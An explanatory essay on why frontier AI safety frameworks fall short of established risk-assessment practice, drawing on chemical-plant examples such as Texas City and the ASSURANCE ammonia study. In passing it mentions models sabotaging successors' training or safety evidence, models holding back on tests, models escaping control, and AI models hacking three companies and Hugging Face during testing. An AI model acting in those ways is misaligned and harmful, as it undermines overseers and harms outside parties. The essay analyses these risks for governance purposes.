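# How frontier AI risk assessments fail in practice despite sound frameworks

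## What a risk assessment does and what AI safety frameworks promise

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI models, publish safety frameworks explaining how they will look for severe dangers in a new model and what they will do about any they find. These dangers include help with making biological weapons and AI systems that escape their operators' control. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had published a framework following the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. The frameworks began as voluntary statements, but lawmakers now build on them. Developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice, and signatories must give a framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1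 million per violation.

Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong, how likely and how bad it would be, and whether the risk is acceptable. Engineers in the chemical industry, nuclear power and space flight have done this for decades, and have made mistakes throughout that time. An AI company that publishes a framework takes on the same work for a product whose behaviour nobody can yet predict well.

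### The steps of an assessment

Suppose a company makes a chemical in a steel vessel using a reaction that gives off heat. Cold water carries the heat away. If the cooling stops, the pressure rises and the vessel may burst.

The assessors start by setting the scope, which covers the equipment, hazards, stages of use and consequences they will consider. They decide, for example, whether to include start-up and cleaning or only normal running, and whether to count deaths in the neighbouring town. They won't estimate the risk from anything they leave out. To find hazards, they go through the plant piece by piece, asking what would happen if a flow stopped or ran backwards, and they read the records of earlier accidents. For each hazard they work out the accident sequences that could lead from a first failure, through the failure of every safeguard, to harm. They estimate how likely each sequence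 is and how severe its outcome would be, and compare the result with an acceptance criterion, the level of risk below which the activity may go ahead. The company should set that level before anyone has seen the estimate. Someone with the authority to do so then decides whether to run the plant, add a safeguard or stop. Afterwards the company has to check whether the plant behaves as the assessors assumed, which matters as much as the earlier steps.

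Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which the chemical industry calls quantitative risk analysis, quantifies these steps. It builds accident sequences out of smaller events and combines their probabilities, mostly using two kinds of diagram.

In a fault tree, the analyst begins with a failure and works backwards to its causes. Let the failure be that the plant's backup cooling does not start when the operators need it. The backup has two pumps, either of which would be enough, and one power line feeds both. It therefore fails if both pumps fail, or if the power line is dead. Say that each pump fails to start in 2 out of 100 attempts, and that the line is dead 6 times in 10,000. Where two things must both go wrong, the analyst multiplies:

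0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004

Where either of two things is enough, the analyst adds:

0.0004 + 0.0006 = 0.001

The backup cooling therefore fails about once in every 1,000 times it is needed. Adding the probabilities double-counts cases in which both causes occur. This makes little difference for rare events (the exact answer here is 0.00099976) but a large one for common events. Two independent causes with a probability of one half each would add up to certainty, but the true probability that at least one occurs is three quarters. Multiplying the pumps' failure probabilities is valid only if the pumps fail independently, and a shared cause, such as a bad batch of seals, would break that assumption.

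An event tree works in the other direction, starting from a first failure and branching forward at each safeguard according to whether it works. For example, the main cooling might stop once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. The fault tree already gives the chance that the backup fails too. If the backup fails, a relief valve should open to release the pressure, but the valve sticks one time in 100.

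| After the main cooling stops | Calculation | Times per year |
|---|---|---|
| Backup cooling starts, no harm | 0.1 × 0.999 | 0.0999 |
| Backup fails, valve opens, batch lost | 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.99 | 0.000099 |
| Backup fails, valve sticks, vessel bursts | 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 | 0.000001 |

The vessel is expected to burst once in a million years. If the company's acceptance criterion is one burst in 100,000 years, the plant passes with a tenfold margin.

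Now suppose the main cooling stops three times in the first two years of operation. That is 1.5 times a year, fifteen times the assumed rate, and it raises the expected frequency of a burst to 0.000015 a year, which is above the limit. The pumps and the valve are as reliable as before and nobody has been hurt, so the company will learn that the plant breaks its own rule only if it counts the stoppages and recalculates the risk.

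The final figure in such an exercise may well be wrong by a factor of ten. The exercise is useful largely because the analysts write down every assumption, so a critic who doubts the 0.02 for the pumps can try another value and see how the answer changes.

### How a safety framework works

An AI company's framework starts from threat models, which describe how a particular harm could happen, including who would cause it, how they would do it, and what the AI model would contribute. From these the company derives a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which it must strengthen its safeguards or halt. It then tests whether each new model has reached the threshold. If a model has, the company needs safeguards to match, such as filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring of users, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model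 and allow whoever holds them to run it). Finally, someone decides whether to release the model.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, contains four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons. One applies to models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain and use such a weapon, and the other to models that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. A third threshold covers sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, above all inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors or with evidence about its own safety. The fourth covers the automation of research, for now only AI research.

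Anthropic defines that last threshold in more detail than the others. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. The new pace must be twice what the company would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest extended progress seen without such help. In the company's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, for a ninefold gain. Doubled progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. The definition is precise about the speed of progress but does not include the probability that anyone is harmed.

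Anthropic's framework leaves room for judgment about what happens when a model reaches a threshold. For each threshold, it lists the company's own plans in one column and stricter recommendations for the whole industry in another. The recommendations call, for example, for a developer to make a "strong argument" that terrorists will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because a careful company that paused alone might let a careless one take the lead. It does promise to delay development in two situations: when it has a clear lead with a model that automates AI research and cannot yet make a strong argument for safety, and when all of its relevant competitors can make that argument and its own precautions fall short of theirs. In other cases, it says it would strongly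 consider a pause.

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold for automated research. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The company did not stop work, but its policy now requires measures including ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of critical AI development and outside review of its findings. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

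Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report. It covers all the models the company has released, and any used only internally that could pose significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports. For each threat, the company must analyse the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve the report and make the final decision. If the justification relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

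Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, follows three "Tracked Categories" of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a new version was on the way. The existing thresholds still applied on 1 September, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity for the first time. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected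 systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI also has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with legal requirements such as those of the EU's AI Act. The two documents overlap, and OpenAI notes that they may define catastrophic risk differently. A model could therefore, at least in principle, pose a catastrophic risk under one definition but not the other.

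Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company set them by identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and determining the minimum ability a model would need to follow each one. Before the company could make a model generally available, an internal governance body had to accept a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. A revision in September 2025 added harmful manipulation of people to the dangers covered.

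### Are the frameworks sound on paper?

The companies follow much of the older discipline in their frameworks. They define a scope, name hazards, outline the routes to harm and specify who decides. Anthropic also requires some follow-up, as each Risk Report must revisit past reports and account for noteworthy changes in the company's safeguards. The frameworks are less developed in the middle of the procedure, where a chemical engineer would estimate a likelihood and compare it with a limit.

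A capability threshold describes how capable a model is. It doesn't specify how likely the model is to cause harm or what likelihood would be too high, so it isn't a limit on risk. Anthropic commits to an overall assessment of risk, but its policy doesn't set a probability that the risk must stay under. The test is whether the benefits justify the risk, and the people who apply it have already seen the risk estimate.

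Anthropic (2026) describes its Risk Reports on its policy page as documents that "quantify risk", but the August edition, *Risk Report* (2026), grades its headline claims in words. It concludes that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment (roughly, a model with harmful aims that testers have missed) is "very unlikely". This conclusion rests on four supporting claims, two rated "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Several weak reasons can add up to a strong one, but only to the extent that they are independent. These may not be, because a model able to deceive its testers could undermine more than one kind of evidence at once. In a fault tree, an analyst would have to state how the four claims combine. The step from "unlikely" to "very unlikely" may well be a matter of judgement, but a reader cannot check it from the verbal grades alone.

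Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, tried to score how far the frameworks as a whole fall short of practice in older industries. They assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they recorded a score, the passages that supported it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

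The median company scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, which develops language models for businesses, scored lowest, at 8%. A hypothetical company that matched the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%. This composite is more informative than the individual scores because it shows where companies could improve by adopting existing practices and where none of them has worked out what to do. On governance, which covers matters like audit and who may overrule whom, the composite reached 75% against a median of 20%, so a company could improve a great deal by copying its rivals. On the analysis and evaluation of risk, the composite reached only 39%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and most scored close to zero on commitments to look for dangers outside their predefined categories.

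The scoring criteria come from a 2025 proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the scoring, and another group might weigh them differently. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement and that they measured whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. They also think low scores may be natural in such a young field. Anthropic's 34% is for a version of its policy that the company rewrote in February 2026. A more generous scorer might have put the median at 30%, but would still have found little in the twelve documents that set a measurable limit on risk, which was the weakest area.

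Collman, Rogero and Brewer reach a harsher verdict in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They write in their own names but come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation known for arguing that creating superintelligent AI would probably end in disaster. They contend that the companies do not meet the baseline expectations of mature fields. In their view, the purpose of risk management is to estimate the total risk of an activity and to halt it if that risk exceeds the benefits. A framework should therefore lead to estimates of the chance that the company fails to foresee a dangerous ability, the chance that it fails to detect one that has arrived, the chance that it has no adequate safeguard, and the risk that remains. In the five frameworks they reviewed, they found no process for producing such probabilities and no statement of how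 much residual risk would be acceptable.

Collman and colleagues argue that a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't show that it lacks one, because a model that fails may have been prompted badly or may have held back. A test result is therefore a lower bound on a model's abilities, and they object that companies treat it as an upper bound. They also argue that guarding against every threat on a list establishes little about the total risk unless someone estimates the risk from threats the list has missed. For example, the version of Anthropic's safety framework they read left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the danger was not yet well understood, yet it also undertook to show that no unevaluated threat model carried substantial risk. They reply that a poor understanding of a danger is not evidence that the danger is small.

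The companies' best answer is that the science is missing. A pump manufacturer can calculate a failure rate from records of many thousands of starts, but nobody has a comparable record of catastrophes caused by AI, and each new model differs from the last. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a threshold has been passed. OpenAI now wants structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). But its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", and says that new and unexpected behaviour at each level of ability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Collman and colleagues are not persuaded by this sort of reply, because they think a guess with a wide margin of error is still worth writing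 down so that others can challenge it and the company can correct it.

The companies' answer is a serious objection to the demand for a risk estimate, but a much weaker one to the demand for a limit. A company needs no data about its models to say what chance of a catastrophe it would accept. It only has to decide how much risk it may impose on other people. Regulators of dangerous plants make that decision before a plant is built. It is therefore difficult to attribute the twelve frameworks' weakness on limits to immature science.

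Some of the MIRI criticism is out of date. Collman and colleagues reviewed an OpenAI document from December 2023, which the company replaced in 2025. They also complained that Anthropic had not published a weighing of risks against benefits. Anthropic now requires one, though still without numbers. They suspect that companies avoid honest estimates because the results would alarm investors and politicians, but nobody can establish the companies' motives by comparing documents.

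These frameworks are sound only in a modest sense. A company that follows its framework faithfully will look for certain known dangers, strengthen its safeguards when it finds them, and record who decided what. This is useful, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had such a document before 2023. But following a framework does not guarantee that the risk is below any particular level.

### Faults in the rules and faults in carrying them out

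When an assessment goes wrong, the cause may be the written rules or the way people applied them. The rules are at fault if people could have followed them perfectly and still missed the danger, as when the chemical company's rules never mention cleaning and the vessel bursts during cleaning. If the rules require a count of cooling failures and nobody kept one, the fault is in the execution. Rewriting the rules can fix only the first kind of failure, and enforcing them more strictly can fix only the second.

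In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and listed a few ways it had not met the letter of its own requirements. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests also lacked basic techniques for eliciting a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Both were faults of execution, but the second was more serious because a test that underestimates a model's ability makes the model look safer than it is. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk.

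Another item on the list is harder to classify. Anthropic's policy had required tests to give warning early enough to cover a sixfold scale-up of the model. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish that safety margin, and it explained that its techniques could not give confident predictions of this kind. This was formally a failure to comply, but the real fault lay in the rule, which required more than the science could support and which nobody at the company knew how to meet. Anthropic changed the rule and also lengthened the interval between tests to six months. People often disagree about whether a revision of this kind fixes a flawed rule or just weakens the safety standard.

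Loose wording makes the distinction harder to apply. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant steps such as pausing development, and often leave unclear who has the final say. Conduct that would breach a strict rule is permitted under a vague one, so the fault lies in the framework rather than in the people applying it. In California, companies can be fined for violating their own frameworks, so a company that commits to less is less exposed to fines. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

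Outside checks have the same limit. Roughly once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it has kept to the policy's main procedural commitments. By design, the review does not assess whether the outcome was safe. It can catch a late test or a missing signature, but it would miss a danger that the policy never told anyone to look for. Some promises are also outside the policy for now. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, announced further voluntary steps in November that the company hopes "to formalize over time".

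## How the choice of scope removes risks from view

When a policy leaves out a danger, the omission usually happens in the first step of the assessment, setting the scope. Critics tend to argue about the estimates instead, because the choice of scope comes before any calculation and rarely has a number attached. But excluding a risk from the scope has the same effect on the total as estimating that risk at zero.

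### Seven analyses of one ammonia plant

The ASSURANCE project, which ran under a European Union contract from May 1998 to April 2001, measured how much such choices matter. Seven experienced teams each analysed the risks of the same ammonia store, and *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compared the results. The teams included the consultancy Det Norske Veritas, the Dutch research institute TNO and the UK's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive.

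Seven teams assessed the risk of accidents at a plant that supplied ammonia to a fertiliser factory. The ammonia came in by ship, lorry and pipeline, and the operators kept it in a refrigerated tank of 15,000 tonnes and ten smaller pressurised tanks. All the teams had the same documents, the same single site visit and the same answers from the staff. Six of them estimated how often each of eleven accidents would happen, while the seventh only counted how many things would have to go wrong before each one. For some accidents, the highest of the six estimates was about 10,000 times the lowest.

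A leak in the 8-inch pipe that feeds the plant shows how experienced analysts could end up so far apart. The basic sum is the length of the pipe times the chance that one metre of it fails in a year. Two of the teams calculated:

50 × 0.0000001 = 0.000005 leaks a year

966 × 0.0000000985 = 0.000095 leaks a year

The two teams agreed almost exactly on the pipe's reliability, at close to one failure a year per 10 million metres. The second team got an answer nineteen times as high because it counted nineteen times as much pipe. Both lengths appear in the plant description, as the distances from the pipeline terminal to the refrigerated tank and to a valve further up the line.

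Another team counted 50 m above ground and 800 m below it, gave the buried part a much lower failure rate, and arrived at 0.000016. The highest estimate, 0.00021, came from the team that counted the least pipe, only 10 m. Most of that estimate came from external damage, so the choice of causes mattered more here than the choice of length. Hours of use also mattered. For a 10-inch pipe elsewhere on the site, one team assumed 100 m in use for 20 hours a year and got 0.00000002, while another assumed 800 m in constant use and got 0.00007.

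The organisers then had the teams repeat the work with common assumptions. Every pipe was now 10 m long, and the main ones ran for 8,000 hours a year. The two teams whose estimates for the 8-inch pipe had differed nineteenfold now both got 0.0000009. For the 10-inch pipe, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates shrank from a factor of 20,000 to about six. For most of the accidents, the estimates still differed by one or two orders of magnitude. The main exception was a lorry coming loose from its unloading arm, where one team had included causes, such as the lorry moving by accident, that it had to guess at because it had no data.

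Lauridsen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the original spread came from how the exercise was run. The organisers had described the accidents ambiguously, and plant staff took less part than they would in a real analysis, where someone could have told the analysts which pipe to measure. Still, the teams found the problem only when they compared their assumptions, and none could have found it by rechecking its own arithmetic.

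Ambiguous terms caused similar problems when the teams estimated consequences. Some took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that its whole contents escaped at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke but the concrete wall around it held, and one assumed that 40% of the roof gave way. These differences were the main reason that estimates of the distance at which the gas could still kill ranged from 250 m to 4,755 m.

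However, the teams largely agreed on the order of the risks. Four of the six ranked the ship's unloading arm breaking or coming loose as the most likely accident, and all agreed that the rupture of a lorry's tank was the least likely. An operator deciding which hazard to fix first would have received much the same advice from any team, but a planner applying a fixed risk limit would have received different advice. The zone in which a resident's yearly risk of death exceeded 1 in 100,000 had an average radius of 125 m in one team's analysis and 1,310 m in another's, although scope accounts for only part of that gap. A badly chosen scope can leave the ranking of risks mostly intact, but it makes comparisons with an acceptance criterion unreliable.

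### Dividing the work and dividing the people

Nobody in ASSURANCE had a stake in the result. When an operator wants approval, the choice of what to include in the assessment can turn a failing result into a passing one, even if every number is correct. The Health and Safety Executive's *Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment*, which draws on 26 case studies, describes two ways this happens.

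Assessing each activity separately can hide the total risk to a person. Suppose a company will accept a risk of death of 1 in 10,000 per worker per year, and a maintenance worker does five jobs, each with a risk of 1 in 20,000. Every job passes when the company assesses it separately, but the worker's total risk is 1 in 4,000, which exceeds the company's limit.

Dividing the exposure among several people, a practice often called salami slicing, can also remove a risk from view. Suppose a job carries a yearly risk of death of 1 in 2,000, five times the limit for one person. If ten workers take turns, each bears a risk of 1 in 20,000 and the job passes, but the chance that it kills somebody this year is still 1 in 2,000. A limit on individual risk cannot reveal this, so the assessor also has to count the expected deaths in the whole group.

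### What the reviews at Texas City left out

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower while restarting a processing unit. Flammable liquid flowed through the relief valves into a drum, then out of a stack open to the air. The vapour exploded, probably set off by an idling vehicle. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reports 15 deaths and 180 injuries.

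Review teams had examined the hazards of the unit in 1993, 1998 and 2003, the first two times under Amoco, which owned the refinery until it merged with BP in 1999. None of the teams identified that an overfilled tower could send liquid into the drum and out of the stack, or examined whether the drum was large enough to hold it. The 1998 team left out two 1994 incidents involving the drum, and the 2003 team left out another from 1999. A separate study in 2003 listed the refinery's top 80 risks of a major accident but did not include the unit.

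Another safety review considered overfilling but concluded that it was not a credible scenario because the tower had a level transmitter and an alarm. But BP never listed these instruments as safety-critical, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no record of work on the transmitter in the five years before the explosion. On the day of the explosion, the transmitter showed a falling level while the tower overfilled, and the alarm did not sound. Once the reviewers had ruled out overfilling, nobody had a strong reason to maintain the two instruments their conclusion depended on.

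All the dead were in or around trailers that BP had put next to the unit as offices for contractors working on a different part of the refinery. BP required further analysis if a trailer would stand within 350 feet (107 m) of a processing unit. The review team correctly noted on BP's checklist that the first trailer would, but nobody on the team had been trained to do the analysis, so they attached a drawing of the trailer's interior instead. BP added nine more trailers in early 2005 without any review. Its instructions were to treat a cluster of trailers as one building, but nobody ever added up the occupants.

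Besides these faults of execution, the rules themselves had faults. The industry guideline behind BP's method normally counted the people in a building as an annual average, which suits a permanent office but not a trailer that contractors fill for a few months. On that basis, twenty people who use a trailer for three months count as five, although an explosion in those months would reach all twenty. This is salami slicing again, with the exposure spread over time instead of over people. The checklist's distance limit was doubtful too. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Preliminary Findings in BP Texas City Refinery Accident* (2005) reported heavy damage to a trailer 600 feet away, well beyond the distance within which BP's checklist called for any analysis.

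BP's traffic rules did not mention start-up, one of the most dangerous stages of a refinery's operation. Its start-up policy required managers to confirm that non-essential people had left the area, but they took none of the steps in the policy.

Other refineries set the scope differently. At the Husky refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, the owners moved contractors' trailers off the site in the early 2000s and from 2013 required blast-resistant trailers during major maintenance. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board later noted that these measures were in place when the refinery exploded in 2018.

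### Which AI models count

AI companies make similar choices, starting with which models to assess. On 14 April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card, the report on tests, risks and safeguards that usually comes with a model. A spokesperson explained that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

This reasoning had some merit. In the same week, OpenAI released o3, a stronger model designed for step-by-step reasoning, and did publish a card for it. OpenAI had concluded that o3 did not reach the High threshold in any of its three tracked categories, so the weaker model probably did not either.

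GPT-4.1 was, however, a substantial update. Willison (2025), in *GPT-4.1*, noted on the day of its release that it scored higher on coding benchmarks than GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, two of OpenAI's earlier models. Developers had been building products on it for a month before OpenAI published its safety scores, which it did when it added the model to ChatGPT and opened a website for such results. According to VentureBeat, GPT-4.1 scored 0.99 out of 1 on standard tests of refusing harmful requests and 0.96 against tricks that people had devised to get past its safeguards. On StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to such tricks, it scored only 0.23, behind o3 and the small GPT-4o-mini.

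The omission is unlikely to have hidden a catastrophic risk, but the test OpenAI applied is worrying. "Frontier" is relative to the best models of the time, which keep improving, so a model may fall short of the frontier and still be more dangerous than anything the company fully assessed two years earlier. By late 2026, there were firmer rules. California's SB-53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it requires developers to publish a report for each new frontier model and each substantially modified version. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover every model the company has released.

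### Which hazards count

OpenAI tracks a hazard under its framework only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or impossible to undo. Most of these conditions direct effort to the worst outcomes, but the measurability condition keeps a severe danger off the list until someone knows how to measure it. An estimate with a wide margin of error would be most useful before then.

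The three companies' lists differ in ways that are hard to attribute to the hazards themselves. Google DeepMind's includes harmful manipulation, and OpenAI's does not. OpenAI's includes cyberattacks, but none of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerns them. Anthropic does protect its public models with monitoring and filters, so the gap doesn't mean that it ignores the danger. It does mean that no defined level of hacking ability obliges the company to do more. The position resembles that of the ammonia teams with their different lengths of pipe, except that nobody has made the companies repeat the exercise with a common list. (Companies have also taken hazards off their lists when revising a framework, a matter of shifting limits more than of first choices.)

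Companies measure some hazards that their frameworks don't cover. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, so about 466 in every million would break it, not counting any safeguards outside the model. This estimate is far more precise than anything the companies publish about biological weapons. But harassment is not a tracked category in OpenAI's framework, so no result on this test would cross one of its thresholds.

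*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) argues that current methods often rely on selective testing and unwritten assumptions about which risks matter. It proposes that assessors work systematically through a system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect, then trace how each might lead to harm. They would estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record their reasons. The paper concedes that no method can guarantee completeness, and an AI system may fail in ways that no assessor listed. The procedure would at least leave a record of the hazards that assessors considered and set aside.

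### Internal use and the testing stage

The largest gap concerns models that a company has not released. Internal deployment means a company's own use of a model, for instance to write code or run experiments. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how this differs from customers' use. Employees often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. The model may also be able to read the company's private code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. Companies accept this because the users are known employees in an environment the company controls, and because restrictions would make the model less useful.

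In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) could still describe the governance of internal deployment as apparently absent. By January 2026 lawmakers had begun to cover it, as the comparison by Kwon and Casper shows:

| Rules | Do they cover internal use? | What the authorities learn |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Apparently, once a company puts a system into service for its own use; systems built solely for scientific research are exempt | The company's general framework and serious incidents; a detailed report only when a model goes on the market |
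| California's SB-53 | Yes, but key terms such as "extensively" have no definition | Quarterly summaries; incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, with the same undefined terms | Quarterly summaries; incidents within 72 hours; a register of developers |
| Proposed US federal act | Enforcement begins only with external release | Code and model weights on request, if officials know which company to ask |

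Neither state provides for independent verification of what the companies report. Users, researchers and journalists can notice problems with a model that a company sells, but for an internal model, officials depend almost entirely on the company's own account.

Testing is another stage that is easy to leave out of scope, since people think of a test as part of the assessment rather than an activity with its own risks. To find out what a model can do at worst, testers have to remove the safeguards, because otherwise they would be measuring the safeguards. The most capable version therefore runs with the least protection. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three companies during testing. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) recounts that the models were running without the monitoring and filters that Anthropic uses on its public versions. OpenAI's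 safeguards were likewise "intentionally not enabled" in the test during which its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that these incidents suggest the evaluations published before a release may not represent how companies use their models. Gioino reports that Chan called the missing safeguards "potentially a factor" in some recent incidents, without naming any. The two companies' admissions are stronger evidence because they establish that safeguards were off when the harm occurred, though not that the usual safeguards would have prevented it.

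By late 2026 the companies had widened their scope. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, has separate measures for three stages: isolated test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment on a large scale after release. OpenAI also calls for safety documentation before a training run continues, which extends the scope to an even earlier point. Anthropic's Risk Reports include an internal model only if it could be significantly more dangerous than those already covered. Somebody has to make that comparison before the full analysis, and the result determines whether the report covers the model.

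Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that employees of both companies fear their unreleased models are too dangerous to release. More than two dozen sources told her that the gap between AI's power and human control over it was widening dangerously fast. These are fears rather than measurements, but if they are justified, the models that most need assessment may never reach the release decision that companies built their frameworks around.

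### Which version gets tested

"GPT-5" refers to a family of models. While training each one, the company saves many copies, called checkpoints, which can differ in ability and behaviour. After training, it may add filters, tools or new instructions. An assessor has to choose which versions to test and then argue that the results hold for the rest.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 focuses on two models, gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, and puts the tests of the others in an appendix. OpenAI treats gpt-5-thinking as having High capability in biology and chemistry. Focusing on a few models is a sensible way to test for dangerous abilities if the company picks the strongest version, because weaker versions are unlikely to have a dangerous ability that the strongest lacks. This reasoning doesn't work for safeguards, because a weaker model can be easier to trick than a stronger one. On StrongReject,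 for example, GPT-4.1 was easier to trick than o3.

Customers also alter the system by writing their own instructions for the model. Testers at the security company SplxAI needed four to five hours to write instructions that made GPT-4.1 behave securely in their tests. One of them told CyberScoop that safety is a moving target each time an organisation changes or upgrades its model. Less expert customers would probably reuse the instructions they had written for the previous model and introduce new weaknesses by doing so. A developer cannot test every combination of model and instructions, so its published scores describe only the ones it tried.

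The problem is worse for internal models, which can change continuously without having a release date. The EU's code calls for a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, but according to Kwon and Casper, the provider decides what counts as material. California and New York don't define which changes require a company to update its disclosures between reports.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 2026) proposes tying the assessment to an exact version of a model. A developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's weights, with an auditor. The developer could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed, ten at first and perhaps ninety later. This would prevent a company from testing one version and quietly using another. annawang also considers starting the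 clock from any checkpoint "sufficiently similar" to the final one. That would save time, but someone would have to judge whether the two checkpoints were similar enough, and the hash was meant to remove that judgment.

### The case for a narrow scope

A company can reasonably focus its risk assessment where the harm would be worst, because it can't assess everything and would probably do all of it badly if it tried. Testers who write a full report on a less capable model have less time for a powerful one. A framework for catastrophic risks that also covered rude replies would overwhelm its readers with minor findings.

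Most of the ASSURANCE teams first dropped the accidents with the mildest consequences, however frequent. They then dropped those in the next-mildest class that were also very unlikely, and kept the worst accidents however improbable they seemed. The seven teams' final lists differed a good deal in detail, but Lauridsen and colleagues report that all the teams had identified the most important events.

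The teams that assessed ammonia hazards had advantages that AI companies lack. Engineers have stored ammonia for decades and know how it escapes and what it does to people. The teams also screened by severity first. At Texas City, the reviewers instead excluded the risk of overfilling the tower because they trusted the safeguards. An assessor who excludes a hazard because its consequences are mild needs to be right about the consequences, but one who relies on a safeguard needs it to keep working for years. Usually nobody checks that it does, because the hazard is no longer in the assessment.

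Severity justifies some of the AI companies' choices, such as leaving harassment to ordinary content tests, and it partly excuses the missing system card for GPT-4.1. But it does not justify leaving out internal deployment and testing, where the models are often the most capable the company has, with more access than any customer would get and fewer safeguards. A company that prioritized by severity would assess those models first.

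## Why analysing the parts separately understates the risk of the whole

After settling the scope, assessors divide the system into pieces small enough to study, such as one tank, one valve or one way of spilling fuel. Different people often analyse different pieces, and someone combines the results. The analysis of each piece can be correct while the estimate of the total risk is far too low. Analysts may multiply the failure rates of safeguards that do not fail independently, or compare the risk of each scenario with a limit meant for all scenarios combined. They may also overlook how the pieces affect one another.

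### Safeguards that fail together

Take a hazard with three barriers, each of which fails 1 time in 100 when someone needs it. If the failures are independent, the analyst can multiply them:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

All three then fail together once in a million times. Now suppose that 5% of each barrier's failures come from a single cause, such as a power cut, that disables all three. Only the remaining 95% are independent:

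0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

0.0095 × 0.0095 × 0.0095 = 0.00000086

Together these come to about 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. That is 500 times the first answer, although each barrier still works 99 times in 100. Nearly all the risk now comes from the power cut. Adding a fourth barrier on the same supply would make almost no difference, but giving one of the three its own supply would reduce the risk to about 1 in 170,000.

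Testing the barriers one at a time cannot reveal the problem, because each fails 1 time in 100 whether or not the failures are related. To be 95% confident that the joint failure rate is below 1 in 2,000, testers would have to challenge all three barriers together about 6,000 times without a joint failure. If nobody knows how the failures are related, individual tests support only the claim that all three fail together no more than 1 time in 100, the rate for one barrier alone.

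### Bhopal

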